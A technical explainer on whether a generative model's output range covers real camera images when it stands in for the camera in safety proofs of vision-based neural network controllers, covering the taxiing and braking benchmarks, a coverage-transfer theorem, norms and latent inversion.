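# Measuring whether a generative model's output range covers real camera images

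## Proofs over generated images and what they leave open

Some aircraft, cars and drones steer by camera. A neural network, called the controller, turns each image into a control action such as a steering angle or a braking command, sometimes by first estimating where the vehicle is. The vehicle's state is the few physical quantities that describe its situation, such as an aircraft's offset from the runway centreline and its heading error (the angle between its nose and the runway). Testing a controller on many runs does not guarantee that it will be safe on the next one, so researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that it can never take the vehicle into an unsafe state.

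Methods already exist for proving the safety of controllers that read the state directly. Controllers that use cameras are harder to verify because a proof has to start from a set of possible inputs, and nobody can write down the set of images a camera may deliver at a given state. A common workaround is to replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images, and prove safety for every image the model can produce. This leaves open whether those images include the ones a real camera would take.

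### Why the set of camera images has no formula

If an aircraft is taxiing three metres left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, its position and heading roughly determine where the runway edge appears in the picture, but not the light, the skid marks on the tarmac, or whether a painted dash of the centreline is in view. Road scenes leave even more open. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) point out that the meaning of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead" depends on what the car looks like, the weather and everything else on the road. Geometric models of the camera can bound the images in structured settings such as a runway landing but struggle elsewhere, as Geng, Li and colleagues note in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025). ArjomandBigdeli,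 Mata and Bak (2024) state in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that no established method exists for real-world images in general.

A safety proof that does without a description of the images and covers every possible array of pixels fails, because some arrays show the runway from a position other than the camera's. A more modest approach takes one photograph and lets each pixel vary a little, but Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that small pixel noise misses changes like lighting and skid marks. Image size is also a problem, because many closed-loop methods divide the input space into cells. For an image of only 128 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2^128 cells, about 3 × 10^38.

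### A generator in the camera's place

Katz and colleagues proposed learning the set from examples. Their method trains a generator G(s, z) on images labelled with the state at which the camera took them. Here s is the state, and z is a short list of numbers, called latent variables, that account for the differences between images at the same state. Choosing an interval for each latent variable defines the latent box, and the range of G at s consists of the images it produces as z varies over that box. A computer can check whether a statement holds for every image in the range.

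The generators in the two main benchmarks are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator is trained with a second network, the discriminator, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive the state. This objective does not require the generator to be able to reproduce any particular training image, and a GAN may produce only some of the kinds of image in its training data, a failure known as mode collapse. A plain GAN also has no component that maps an image back to the z that would produce it.

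A variational autoencoder has both an encoder, which maps an image to a probability distribution over latent values, and a decoder, which maps latent values to an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction while keeping the encoder's distributions close to a simple one, usually a Gaussian (Cai and Koutsoukos, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many passes through a network. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names them as an alternative to GANs for this purpose, though each extra pass would add more network for the proof to cover.

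### From images to reachable states

The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network that maps a state and latent values to an action. For the taxiing aircraft, this network has four inputs, while the controller alone has 128. Closing the loop with the joined network gives the surrogate system, in which the generator replaces the camera and everything else is unchanged.

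The proof then divides the states into small rectangular cells and uses a verifier to bound the action in each one. A verifier is software that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, in this case all states in the cell combined with all of the latent box. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports that α,β-CROWN took first place in the field's 2026 competition. This verifier carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, which is harder at nonlinear units. A ReLU unit, for example, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for the rest, so its graph has a kink. Where the sign of the input is uncertain, the verifier encloses the kink between straight lines, which gives valid but loose bounds. If the final bounds are too loose to settle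 the question, the verifier divides the input set or treats a unit's two cases separately, then bounds each piece. These tools are now commonly tested on generators. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes among its benchmarks a conditional GAN that draws a vehicle at a requested distance.

Next come the dynamics, the equations that turn a state and an action into the next state. For the aircraft, with offset p, heading error θ, steering angle φ, speed v, wheelbase L and time step Δt, they are

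p′ = p + v Δt sin θ  and  θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ.

Sine and tangent both increase over the angles in question. The largest possible p′ therefore comes from putting the cell's largest p and θ into the first equation, and the largest θ′ comes from putting the largest θ and the verifier's upper bound on φ into the second. The smallest p′ and θ′ come from the corresponding lower values. These four values define a rectangle that contains every possible next state, and the method marks every cell the rectangle touches as reachable. Repeating this from the marked cells gives an outer bound on the reachable set, which is the set of all states the surrogate system can enter within a given number of steps.

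The computed set includes every state the surrogate system can reach, and possibly some it can't, because every approximation here is an overestimate. The surrogate system is therefore safe if the set contains no unsafe states. If the set does contain some, the system may be able to reach them, or the bounds may be too loose.

### The taxiing and braking benchmarks

Two tasks recur throughout this line of work, and simulators supply the "real" images in both.

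| | Aircraft taxiing | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Source of images | X-Plane 11 flight simulator | CARLA driving simulator |
| Controller's image | 8×16, greyscale | 32×32, greyscale or colour |
| State | offset from centreline, heading error | distance to a stopped vehicle, speed |
| Generator's inputs | both state variables, two latents | distance, four latents |
| Latent box | ±0.8 for each latent | ±0.01 for each latent |
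| Cells | 128×128, over ±11 m and ±30° | 100×100, over 0–60 m and 0–30 m/s |
| Property | stay within 10 m of the centreline and converge towards it | stop before reaching the vehicle |

For the taxiing task, Katz and colleagues gathered 10,000 simulated frames from a wing-mounted camera along a single 200-metre stretch of one runway. The original pictures were 200×360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers, and preprocessing shrank them to 128. The verification tools of the time mostly needed small, simple networks, so the team first trained a convolutional GAN and then trained a smaller network to imitate it. Strictly speaking the proof covers the imitation. It also covers less of the latent space than training used: the latents ran from −1 to 1 in training, but images near the edge of that square often had visible artefacts, and the team cut the box to ±0.8, which keeps 64 per cent of the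 area. (They also measured how close the generator comes to its training frames.)

Over that range, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. On the runway, the analysis was inconclusive only for starting cells near an edge with the nose pointing outwards. They also proved that from any start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there. Cai and colleagues later tightened the second result by tracking how the action depends on the state and analysing two control steps as one large network. Their final region has 240 cells, compared with 661 when they ran the earlier method.

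In the braking task, the controller estimates the distance from the image and receives the speed directly. Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 random simulations in each of the 10,000 cells, using the greyscale generator, and found crashes in 3,463 cells. In most of these cells, probably no network could have prevented the crashes. With the constants in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), full braking slows the car by about 7.9 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes about 57 metres, and no controller could stop in time in roughly 31 per cent of the grid.

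Analysing one control step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the remaining cells safe, not even for a nearly stationary car almost 60 metres away. The controller acts 20 times a second, so at 10 m/s the car covers half a metre between actions, less than the width of a cell. The computed rectangle therefore extends into the next cell, the method counts that whole cell as reachable, and after enough repetitions the bound reaches the obstacle. Treating three steps as one network let them verify 2,669 cells but left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues have since settled all of them. On the same released generator, they verified 6,536 cells and found crashes in the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. An analysis that works backwards from the collision accounted for the largest share of the verified cells. They make no claim about rounding errors inside the bounding software.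 The colour version, for which they replaced the GAN with a world model (another kind of learned image generator), is still partly open at 20 actions a second.

### The gap between the range and the camera

The greyscale braking problem is solved for the surrogate system. From every state in the 6,536 verified cells, the surrogate car provably stops in time, whatever latent values are chosen from the box at each step. The real car acts on camera frames, which are not part of the theorem, so extending the result to that car requires a further premise about how those frames relate to the generator's range. Akinwande and colleagues state explicitly that no formal guarantee connects their surrogates to the camera, and Cai and colleagues likewise say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

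If a generative model's output range includes images that no camera would produce, the proof gets harder, but a proof that succeeds is still valid. Leaving out images that the camera does produce makes the proof easier, but it then covers less than it appears to. Shrinking the latent box can never make a safe cell of the surrogate system unsafe, so a high count of verified cells is no evidence that the box was large enough.

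Geng and colleagues argue that because latent variables have no physical meaning, their bounds have to be set wide, and the verifier ends up checking far more images than the camera ever produces. Their remedy drops the latents and generates exactly one image per state, which makes the bounds tight but cannot represent differences between real frames taken at the same state. In the braking benchmark, the bounds may instead be too narrow. Its generator's four latents follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proof restricts each to ±0.01, a box that a random draw from the training distribution lands in about four times in a billion. This may matter little if the generator barely responds to its latents and the images outside the box look much like those inside, but neither the box nor the proof can establish that.

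Neither benchmark has used photographs. Ma and colleagues are an exception in this literature because, for one experiment, they adjusted a generator with 400 hand-labelled images from a camera on a miniature car.

An earlier version of the braking system shows what can happen when a kind of image is missing from the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos trained its distance estimator in CARLA with precipitation set between 0 and 20, on a scale that goes up to 100. On test images from the same conditions, it was off by 0.56 metres on average. When they increased the rain beyond that range during one simulated run, the error rose to almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle in front. The simulated rain changed only the picture, not how the car behaved, so the equations of motion in a safety proof would still have been exactly right. But a generator trained on the same light-rain frames would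 have had no examples of heavy rain, so a correct proof over its range might not have covered any frames from the crash.

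## What a proof needs from the generator before it applies to real frames

Frames taken in heavy rain are clearly missing from a generator's range, but ordinary frames are harder to judge. Almost any photograph will differ a little from every image the generator can produce, so whether the proof applies to it depends on what kind of match the proof requires. The table lists four possible kinds of match, where o is a real frame from state s, z is a point in the latent box, and C(o) is the action the controller C outputs on that frame.

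| Relation | Condition on the frame | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact membership of the range | o = G(s′, z) for some state s′ and some z | Only if s′ is the true state s |
| Cover at the correct state | o = G(s, z) for some z | Yes |
| Cover within ε | ‖o − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z | Yes, if the verifier also checked every image within ε of the range |
| Equivalence for the controller | C(o) = C(G(s, z)) for some z | Yes |

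The proof applies to a real frame if the generator can produce that frame from the car's true state s, because the verifier has then already included the controller's action on that image among the actions possible at s. Producing the frame from some other state is not enough. Suppose every stopped vehicle in the training data was a van, and the car is now 10 metres behind a small hatchback. In a 32×32 image, the hatchback may look just like a van 15 metres away. The frame is then in the generator's range, but the verifier has checked the controller's response to it only for a car with 15 metres left to stop in, so the proof doesn't cover the same response with 10 metres left.

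A generator covers a set of frames within ε if every frame has a projection distance of at most ε, so frames need only be close to generated images, not equal to them. The projection distance of a frame is its distance to the closest image in the generator's range at the same state. The controller may still act differently on the frame than on that image, because networks sometimes react strongly to small changes in pixels. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work that found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway. A proof can therefore rely on closeness only if the verifier has also checked the images near the generated ones.

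Equivalence for the controller does not depend on how the images look. Geng and colleagues point out that the camera affects the closed loop only through the controller, so a surrogate has to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. Two frames with different hills behind the runway may differ greatly in pixel values and still produce the same steering angle. For the proof, it would even be enough for the action on each real frame to fall within the bounds the verifier computed for that state's cell. The drawback is that equivalence is specific to one controller. Retraining the controller can destroy it even if the camera and generator stay the same, but does not affect the distances between images.

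### Why exact matches fail

The taxiing generator has four inputs: two state variables and two latents. It is a ReLU network, so it divides its input space into finitely many regions and acts on each as a linear map plus a constant. Such a map cannot raise the dimension of a set, so the output from each region is a flat patch of at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional space of images. Finitely many such patches have zero volume in that space, just as finitely many flat surfaces have zero volume in a room. At a fixed state only the latents vary, so the patches have at most two dimensions. In the greyscale braking benchmark, the generator has five inputs, so its outputs form at most a five-dimensional set in a 1,024-dimensional space of images.

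A real camera adds some noise to each of the 128 pixels independently, so the probability that a frame lands exactly on a set of zero volume, such as the generator's range, is zero. Digital images have a finite number of brightness levels, so "zero" is an idealisation, but counting the possible images supports the same conclusion. Four 32-bit inputs can produce at most 2^128 images, while 128 pixels with 256 levels each allow 2^1024. Without doing this count, Katz and colleagues also considered exact reproduction unlikely. They wanted to know the probability that a random training image lies in the generator's range, but measured the distance to the closest generated image instead.

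Simulator frames are a partial exception. With the light and weather fixed, an X-Plane frame depends only on the aircraft's offset, its heading error and its position along the runway, so the frames form a three-dimensional set. Dimension alone therefore doesn't rule out a four-input network reproducing all of them. But the network would still have to match the simulator's output at every pixel, and its training doesn't ensure that.

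Adding latents does not help until there are very many of them. Ma and colleagues use ten latents in their main experiments and test up to 64. For the taxiing aircraft, 64 latents and two state variables make 66 dimensions, well short of the 128 needed.

The difficulty is familiar outside control. People who verify neural networks seldom use latent-space sets as inputs, and *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) puts this down to a valid concern that nothing guarantees mathematically that such sets are complete. (An LVM is a latent variable model, the general name for generators of this kind.)

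### Two extreme generators

A generator for the braking task could ignore its inputs and always output the same close-up of a stopped vehicle. If the controller brakes fully on that image, the surrogate car brakes fully from every state and stops in time wherever that is physically possible. The proof would be correct, and no other generator could yield more safe cells, but the proof would apply to almost no real frames.

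A generator with one image per state, like the one Geng and colleagues train, is far more reasonable, but its coverage is still limited. If two real frames from the same state are a distance D apart, then by the triangle inequality the generator's single image is at least D/2 away from one of them. The smallest possible ε is therefore at least half the largest distance between any two real frames from the same state, however good the training. Geng and colleagues avoid this limit in their formulation because they define the camera, too, as a function of the state alone. That can be accurate in a simulator with fixed scenery, but it is false outdoors, where a cloud can change the image without changing the state.

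At the other extreme, a generator could take the pixels themselves as its latent variables and output them unchanged. Its range at every state is the set of all images, so it covers every frame at the correct state with ε = 0 and satisfies all four relations in the table. But it is useless, because an aircraft close to the right-hand edge of the runway may receive the picture from the left-hand edge, and a controller that steers towards the centreline will then steer right. The proof can succeed only if the vehicle stays safe under every action the controller can output, in any order.

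VSRL, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues use for comparison, comes close to this. It trains a controller by reinforcement learning and verifies it over its complete input space. Training failed entirely for a drone with 64×64 images, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the computation needed to verify over so many pixels.

Widening the latent box, adding latents and raising ε all enlarge the generator's set of images, which improves coverage but makes the proof harder. A coverage figure therefore means little unless we also know what the verifier could still prove over the same set.

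### The transfer theorem

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that carries safety over from the generator to the camera. They write the camera as a function h(s, ω), where ω stands for everything besides the state that affects the picture, such as lighting and road texture. Nobody knows h, but the theorem needs only one assumption about it:

sup over s and ω of [ inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ] ≤ ε.

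The inner part is the projection distance of the frame h(s, ω). The infimum is a minimum if the latent box is closed and bounded and the generator is continuous. The outer part is the supremum of the projection distances over all states and conditions, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. In words, the generator covers all real frames within ε.

The argument compares two families of sets. Write the dynamics as f(s, a), where a is the action. Starting from one initial state s₀, let R(t) contain the states the real system can be in at step t, and let Q(t) be the corresponding set for a surrogate system with an allowance of ε around each image:

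R(t+1) = { f(s, C(h(s, ω))) : s in R(t), any ω }

Q(t+1) = { f(s, C(o)) : s in Q(t), ‖o − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z in the latent box }

R(t) lies inside Q(t) at every step, and the proof is by induction. At step 0 both sets contain only s₀. Now suppose R(t) lies inside Q(t), and take any state the real system can enter next. It has the form f(s, C(o)), where s is in R(t) and o is the frame the camera took there. By the induction hypothesis, s is also in Q(t). By the assumption, some generated image G(s, z) is within ε of o. So f(s, C(o)) is in Q(t+1), which shows that R(t+1) lies inside Q(t+1). Therefore, if no Q(t) up to step K contains an unsafe state, no R(t) does either. A verifier computes a larger set that contains Q(t), so the real system is still safe up to step K if none of these larger sets contains an unsafe state.

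The argument is sound, and some of its conditions are weaker than they look. The induction uses the assumption only at states the real system actually enters. Those states lie inside the sets the verifier computes, so the generator needs to cover real images only within those sets. If an aircraft provably stays within 10 degrees of straight ahead, for example, its generator need not cover real images at 30 degrees. The theorem also doesn't restrict how conditions change over time. The definition of R(t+1) allows a different ω at each step, so the sunlight may change 20 times a second. The surrogate can also change its latents between steps.

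Ma and colleagues also assume that the dynamics f are known, so an error in the equations of motion invalidates the argument, just as an uncovered frame does. The coverage assumption and the verification must use the same latent box. In the taxiing benchmark, the proof uses latents between −0.8 and 0.8, so a frame that the generator can approximate only with a latent value of 0.95 does not count as covered. The verifier must also check every image within ε of the generator's range, including images the generator cannot produce.

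One way to meet the last condition is to add a separate error term to each pixel between the generator and the controller. The joined network for the taxiing aircraft then has 132 inputs instead of four, which undoes part of the reduction in inputs that the generator was meant to provide. The verifier does not have to divide the 128 new inputs into cells, because it can bound their combined effect on the action, but the bounds get looser as ε grows. If the action changes by at most L for each unit of image distance, an allowance of ε widens the range of possible actions by up to Lε on each side at every step. The braking benchmark can tolerate little widening, because the one-step analysis by Cai and colleagues verified no cell even without an allowance.

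Ma and colleagues do not report the allowance ε used in their verification runs, either in the conference paper or in an earlier version of it. If ε was 0, the runs bounded only the surrogate system, and the theorem would apply only if every real frame lay exactly in the generator's range, which pixel noise rules out for a physical camera. If ε was positive, its value is needed for comparison with the distances of real frames from the range. Either way, the published safety probabilities hold for the generator, but whether they extend to the camera depends on the unreported ε.

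### A worst-case assumption and an average measurement

Ma and colleagues tested their assumption, which few others in this literature attempt. They trained generators with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16, 32 and 64 latents for each of four settings: an aircraft in the X-Plane simulator, a car in CARLA, a drone in AirSim and a physical miniature car. For each image in a separate test set, they used gradient descent to search for the latent values that minimise the mean squared pixel difference between the generated image and the test image. Averaged over the test images, this error fell rapidly in all four settings as the number of latents grew, and they judge the approximation good even with relatively few.

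The search may miss the best latent values, in which case the true errors are smaller than the reported ones, so Ma and colleagues are right to call the evaluation pessimistic in this respect. The search must also stay within the latent box used in the proof, and they do not say in the conference paper whether it did. The bigger problem is that they report an average error, while the theorem needs a bound on the error for the worst frame.

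Suppose that, of 1,000 test frames with 128 pixels each and brightness from 0 to 1, 990 have a mean squared error of 0.001 and the other ten, all taken in low sun, have an error of 0.1. The average is about 0.002, which looks excellent. But in Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), the ordinary frames are about 0.36 from the generator's range and the low-sun frames about 3.6. A verifier that allows for ε = 0.5, roughly the distance implied by the average error, would fail to cover all ten low-sun frames.

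An average does limit how common large errors can be. By Markov's inequality, at most one frame in 100 can have a squared error more than 100 times the true average, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance more than ten times the root-mean-square distance. The average therefore gives a quantile, a distance that all but a given share of frames stay below. In the example, the 99 per cent quantile is 0.36, but the low sun still can't be detected from that number alone.

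A quantile is better than an average but still too weak for the induction, which requires every frame in a run to be covered. In the version of the braking task that Akinwande and colleagues specify, a run lasts 11.9 seconds at 20 frames a second, or 238 frames. If one frame in 100 is uncovered and the misses are independent, only about 9 per cent of runs have no uncovered frames. The taxiing controller updates its steering once a second for 16 seconds, so under the same assumption 85 per cent of its runs have none. Real misses are unlikely to be independent. Those caused by low sun, for example, would come in long stretches, which would leave more runs with no misses. The theorem stops applying to a run at its first uncovered frame, although that frame need not cause an accident.

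A finite set of photographs cannot prove that every real frame, across all states and conditions, lies within a distance ε of some generated image. Sampling can at best bound the share of frames that lie farther away than ε, and only for frames from the same source as the sample. A single frame can refute the assumption for a given ε, but only with proof that no generated image lies within ε of it, which a gradient search cannot provide.

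The improvement with more latents is also ambiguous, because adding latents makes it easier for the generator to fit any image. With as many latents as pixels, it could reproduce every image perfectly, including images unrelated to roads. We would therefore expect the error to fall whether the generator has learned how light and road texture vary or can simply fit more images of any kind. To distinguish these explanations, one could measure how far the same generator's range is from images that should lie outside it, such as frames from a different state, or check how much the verifier can still prove as the latents increase. Ma and colleagues list the small number of latents among the limitations of their method.

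### How the choice of norm changes ε

Two frames may be equally far from the range by one measure but at very different distances by another. For example, one 128-pixel frame might match a generated image except for a glint that turns one pixel from black to white, while another is brighter than the generated image by 0.088 at every pixel. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.008 and a Euclidean distance of about 1. The largest difference in any single pixel (the maximum norm) is 1 for the frame with the glint and 0.088 for the brighter frame.

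Under the maximum norm, ε = 0.1 covers the brighter frame but not the one with the glint. Covering the glint takes ε = 1, which admits every possible image because brightness runs only from 0 to 1. Under the Euclidean norm, ε = 1 covers both frames without admitting everything. The Euclidean norm can therefore cover localised errors while admitting far fewer other images, whereas the maximum norm suits small errors spread over the whole picture.

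The norm also affects how far the action can move, so an allowance ε is not informative unless its norm is stated. For a controller that outputs a weighted sum of the pixels, an allowance of ε in the maximum norm can shift the action by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the Euclidean norm, the limit is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If all the weights are equal, the first shift is about 11 times the second for 128 pixels and 32 times for a 32×32 image.

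The theorem doesn't specify a norm, because the induction works for any norm as long as the assumption and the verifier use the same one. Ma and colleagues test the assumption with mean squared error, which converts directly into Euclidean distance. In their earlier version, they wrote the allowance as G(s, z) ± ε, which reads more naturally as a limit on each pixel. Replacing a Euclidean bound with a maximum-norm bound of the same ε is safe, because no single pixel can be off by more than the Euclidean distance, but the new bound may allow far more images than necessary. Converting a maximum-norm bound to a Euclidean one requires multiplying ε by the square root of the number of pixels.

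None of these norms reflects what matters for driving. Suppose a distant stopped vehicle takes up four pixels of a 32×32 frame and differs from the road by 0.5 in brightness. A generator that leaves out the vehicle has a mean squared error of just under 0.001. The Euclidean distance is 1, the same as for brightening the entire frame by about 0.03, which few people would notice.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two surrogates, as Akinwande and colleagues found on held-out simulator frames. They used root mean square error, where lower is better, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. For the taxiing task, Katz and colleagues' small network is slightly better than the convolutional GAN it imitates on error (0.0407 against 0.0414) but slightly worse on structural similarity (0.849 against 0.855).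 For greyscale braking, Akinwande and colleagues' own world model has an error only about 10 per cent below the GAN's (0.167 against 0.186), but its structural similarity is much higher (0.713 against 0.449). They explain that the GAN gets the scene's overall brightness roughly right but loses its structure. These measurements too are averages, so they help in choosing between surrogates but do not give a value for ε.

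Their world model does make the missing assumption easier to state. Its latents are physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own interval, and it is trained using their true values from the simulator. The latent box therefore corresponds to a definite set of conditions, and one can compare a real frame with the image generated for the same conditions instead of searching for the best match. This distance is an upper bound on the projection distance. A GAN's latents are unlabelled, so it is hard even to specify which real frames the box should cover.

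### Sampling initial states

Ma and colleagues' first theorem concerns one initial state at a time. Checking all of them is expensive, so their second theorem relies on a random sample. It takes N initial states drawn independently from the distribution of states in which the vehicle starts, and the verifier tries to prove safety from each one over K steps and for all latent values in the box. If it succeeds for V of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the probability that a new initial state is safe is at least

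V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

The subtracted term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the share of successes in a sample of N differs from the true share by η or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nη²), and setting this bound equal to δ and solving for η gives the square root. Ma and colleagues use 2,000 initial states and δ = 0.05, so the term is √(3.69/4,000), or about 0.03. If the verifier succeeds for all 2,000, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 97 per cent of initial states are safe.

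They call the approach semi-probabilistic because it treats only the initial state as random and assumes the worst case for the images. To count as safe, the three vehicles that follow a path must stay within a set distance of the centre, and the drone must fly at an altitude between 0.2 and 15 metres and keep its roll and pitch within 1.2 radians. In all four settings, their training method gave markedly higher lower bounds on the probability of safety than the three methods they compared it with.

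The formula does not contain ε. It assumes coverage, and a larger sample does not support that assumption. With 20,000 initial states, the subtracted term would shrink to about 0.01, but the camera could still produce frames far from any the verifier checked. The 95 per cent confidence refers only to the draw of initial states. If coverage fails, the 97 per cent figure applies only to the surrogate system.

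The same caution applies when the bound is used to compare generators. In the X-Plane setting, Ma and colleagues replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and found that controllers trained with the GAN earned higher rewards and had better safety bounds. This result can help in choosing a generator for training, but it does not show that the GAN covers real frames better, because a narrower output range also makes safety easier to prove.

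### The miniature car

Only the physical experiment applies the assumption to photographs. An F1Tenth, an open-source racing car at one tenth of full scale, follows a lane through a miniature city using a front-facing camera. Ma and colleagues started with their CARLA generator, trained on 20,000 simulated images from several towns and a variety of conditions, and continued its training on the 400 hand-labelled photographs from the miniature city. The controller receives an 8×16 greyscale image, so the generator has to match the photographs only after they are reduced to that format. This makes coverage much easier to achieve because the reduction removes most fine detail.

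The test of the assumption included this car, and the average error again fell as the number of latents grew. The conference paper does not give the number of photographs in the test set or the largest error on any one of them. The theorem requires a match at the true state, but labels made by hand, unlike those from a simulator, can be off by a few centimetres. The search then looks for the closest image at a slightly wrong state, and the distance it finds may be too large or too small.

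Even with a worst-case figure, the experiment's result would apply mainly to the conditions on the days when the team took the pictures. The 400 photographs come from one indoor model city, so they contain no rain or low sun. They could also easily miss conditions that are rare within the city. A condition that appears in one frame out of 1,000 has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from 400 independently drawn frames, and pictures taken one after another along the same route are less varied than independent draws.

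## Finding the generated image closest to a real frame

To decide whether one photograph from the model city lies within ε of the generator's range, we need its projection distance, and finding that takes a search. The search holds the state s at its true value and looks for the latent values z in the latent box that minimise

‖G(s, z) − o‖,

where o is the frame. Researchers call this inversion, because it goes from an image back to the latent values that produce it, or at least produce something similar.

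For any z in the box, the distance between its generated image and the frame is an upper bound on the projection distance, because the closest image can't be farther away than that one. A single z with a distance of ε or less therefore proves that the frame is covered, no matter how that z was found. Proving that a frame is not covered requires a certified lower bound that holds for every z in the box, which most inversion methods do not provide.

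### Gradient descent and restarts

The usual method starts from some z, computes how the distance changes with each latent variable, takes a small step in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats. It works on any generator whose gradients are available, but it can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours yet far from the best.

A toy generator shows how. It has one latent variable between −1 and 1 and produces two "pixels", G(z) = (z, z²), so its range is an arc of a parabola. The frame is (0.2, 1). The squared distance is

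(z − 0.2)² + (z² − 1)²,

and its slope, 4z³ − 2z − 0.4, is zero near z = −0.57, −0.22 and 0.79. The middle value is the top of a hump, with a valley on either side. Descent from z = −1 slides into the left valley and stops near −0.57, at a distance of 1.02. Descent from z = 1 stops near 0.79, at a distance of 0.70, which is the true minimum. With ε = 0.8 the frame is covered, but someone who ran only the first search would have no sign of it.

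Restarting from random points helps. About 39 per cent of the interval lies to the left of the hump, so five random starts all end in the wrong valley about once in 110 attempts. But that calculation relies on knowing where the hump is. For a trained generator, nobody knows how many valleys there are or how narrow the deepest one is, so ten runs that agree are encouraging but don't prove that they found the deepest valley. Restarts also take time. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) report in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that inverting a single image of a handwritten digit by gradient descent took several minutes on average and sometimes needed several restarts.

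Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Generator Reversal*, proved that if the target is exactly G(z*) for some z*, and the generator G is locally invertible there, the squared error is convex at z*. Descent that starts close enough should therefore find z*. But a noisy camera frame is almost never exactly in the generator's range, and a random start may not be close enough.

An encoder, a second network trained to guess z from an image, can provide a better starting point. In the toy example, an encoder that read off the first pixel would start the search at 0.2, on the same side of the hump as the true minimum, so descent would reach it. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, warn against relying on the encoder alone. It may overfit to its training examples, so a poor reconstruction may be due to the encoder rather than the generator.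 If descent follows, the encoder only chooses where to start, so a bad guess can make the upper bound looser but not invalid.

### Solving for one layer at a time

Lei and colleagues work backwards from the image, one layer at a time, instead of using gradient descent. Each layer of a ReLU network computes ReLU(Wx + b) from its input x. A positive output must equal the corresponding entry of Wx + b, because ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, while a zero output means that the entry is zero or negative. These equations and inequalities form a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Solving it for the last layer gives a possible input to that layer, which becomes the target output for the layer before it, and so on back to z.

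Many inputs to a layer may produce the same output, and the solver may pick one that the earlier layers cannot produce. For two layers, the set of latent values that give the right image need not be convex. Lei and colleagues proved that if the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian and every layer has at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs, then with high probability each step has a unique solution and the whole inversion takes polynomial time.

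The taxiing generator does not meet these conditions. It has four inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and 128 output pixels, so only its first layer expands and its last layer halves the number of values. Its weights are also no longer random after training.

For frames that differ slightly from a generated image, Lei and colleagues loosen each equation by a tolerance. Their bound on the largest error in the recovered latents then grows by a factor of 2/c with each layer, where c depends on the weights. With c = 1 and five layers, a pixel error of 0.01 could become a latent error of 0.32. The bound holds only if the frame is a generated image plus a small error, which is what a coverage test has to find out. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) describes a related layer-by-layer algorithm, Latent-Pursuit, which rules out some impossible solutions by making more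 use of the zeros and requiring the values between layers to be non-negative, as they always are in a ReLU network. Whichever method produced z, the distance between the frame and the image generated from z is an upper bound on the frame's distance to the closest generated image, but a failed run does not show that the frame is uncovered.

### Lower bounds by branch and bound

A verifier can supply the lower bound. Given a piece of the latent box, it computes the lowest and highest possible values for each pixel. All images from that piece lie within these ranges, so the distance from the frame to the nearest point within them is a lower bound on its distance to any of those images. Branch and bound can discard any piece whose lower bound exceeds the best distance found so far. If a bound is too low to be useful, the method splits the piece and computes bounds for the smaller pieces. For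 the toy generator, this can be done by hand.

On the full interval, z ranges from −1 to 1 and z² from 0 to 1. The frame (0.2, 1) is inside that rectangle, so the lower bound on the distance is zero. Splitting the interval into five pieces gives a much higher lower bound.

| Values of z | Values of z² | Lower bound on distance to (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.78 |
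| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.55 |

No generated image is closer to the frame than 0.53. If ε is 0.5, this proves that the frame is not covered, which gradient descent could not have proved however long it ran. Halving the last two pieces raises the bound to almost 0.60, and further splitting brings it arbitrarily close to 0.70. If the goal is only to decide whether the frame is covered for a given ε, the search can stop as soon as it finds an image within ε of the frame or every piece has a lower bound above ε.

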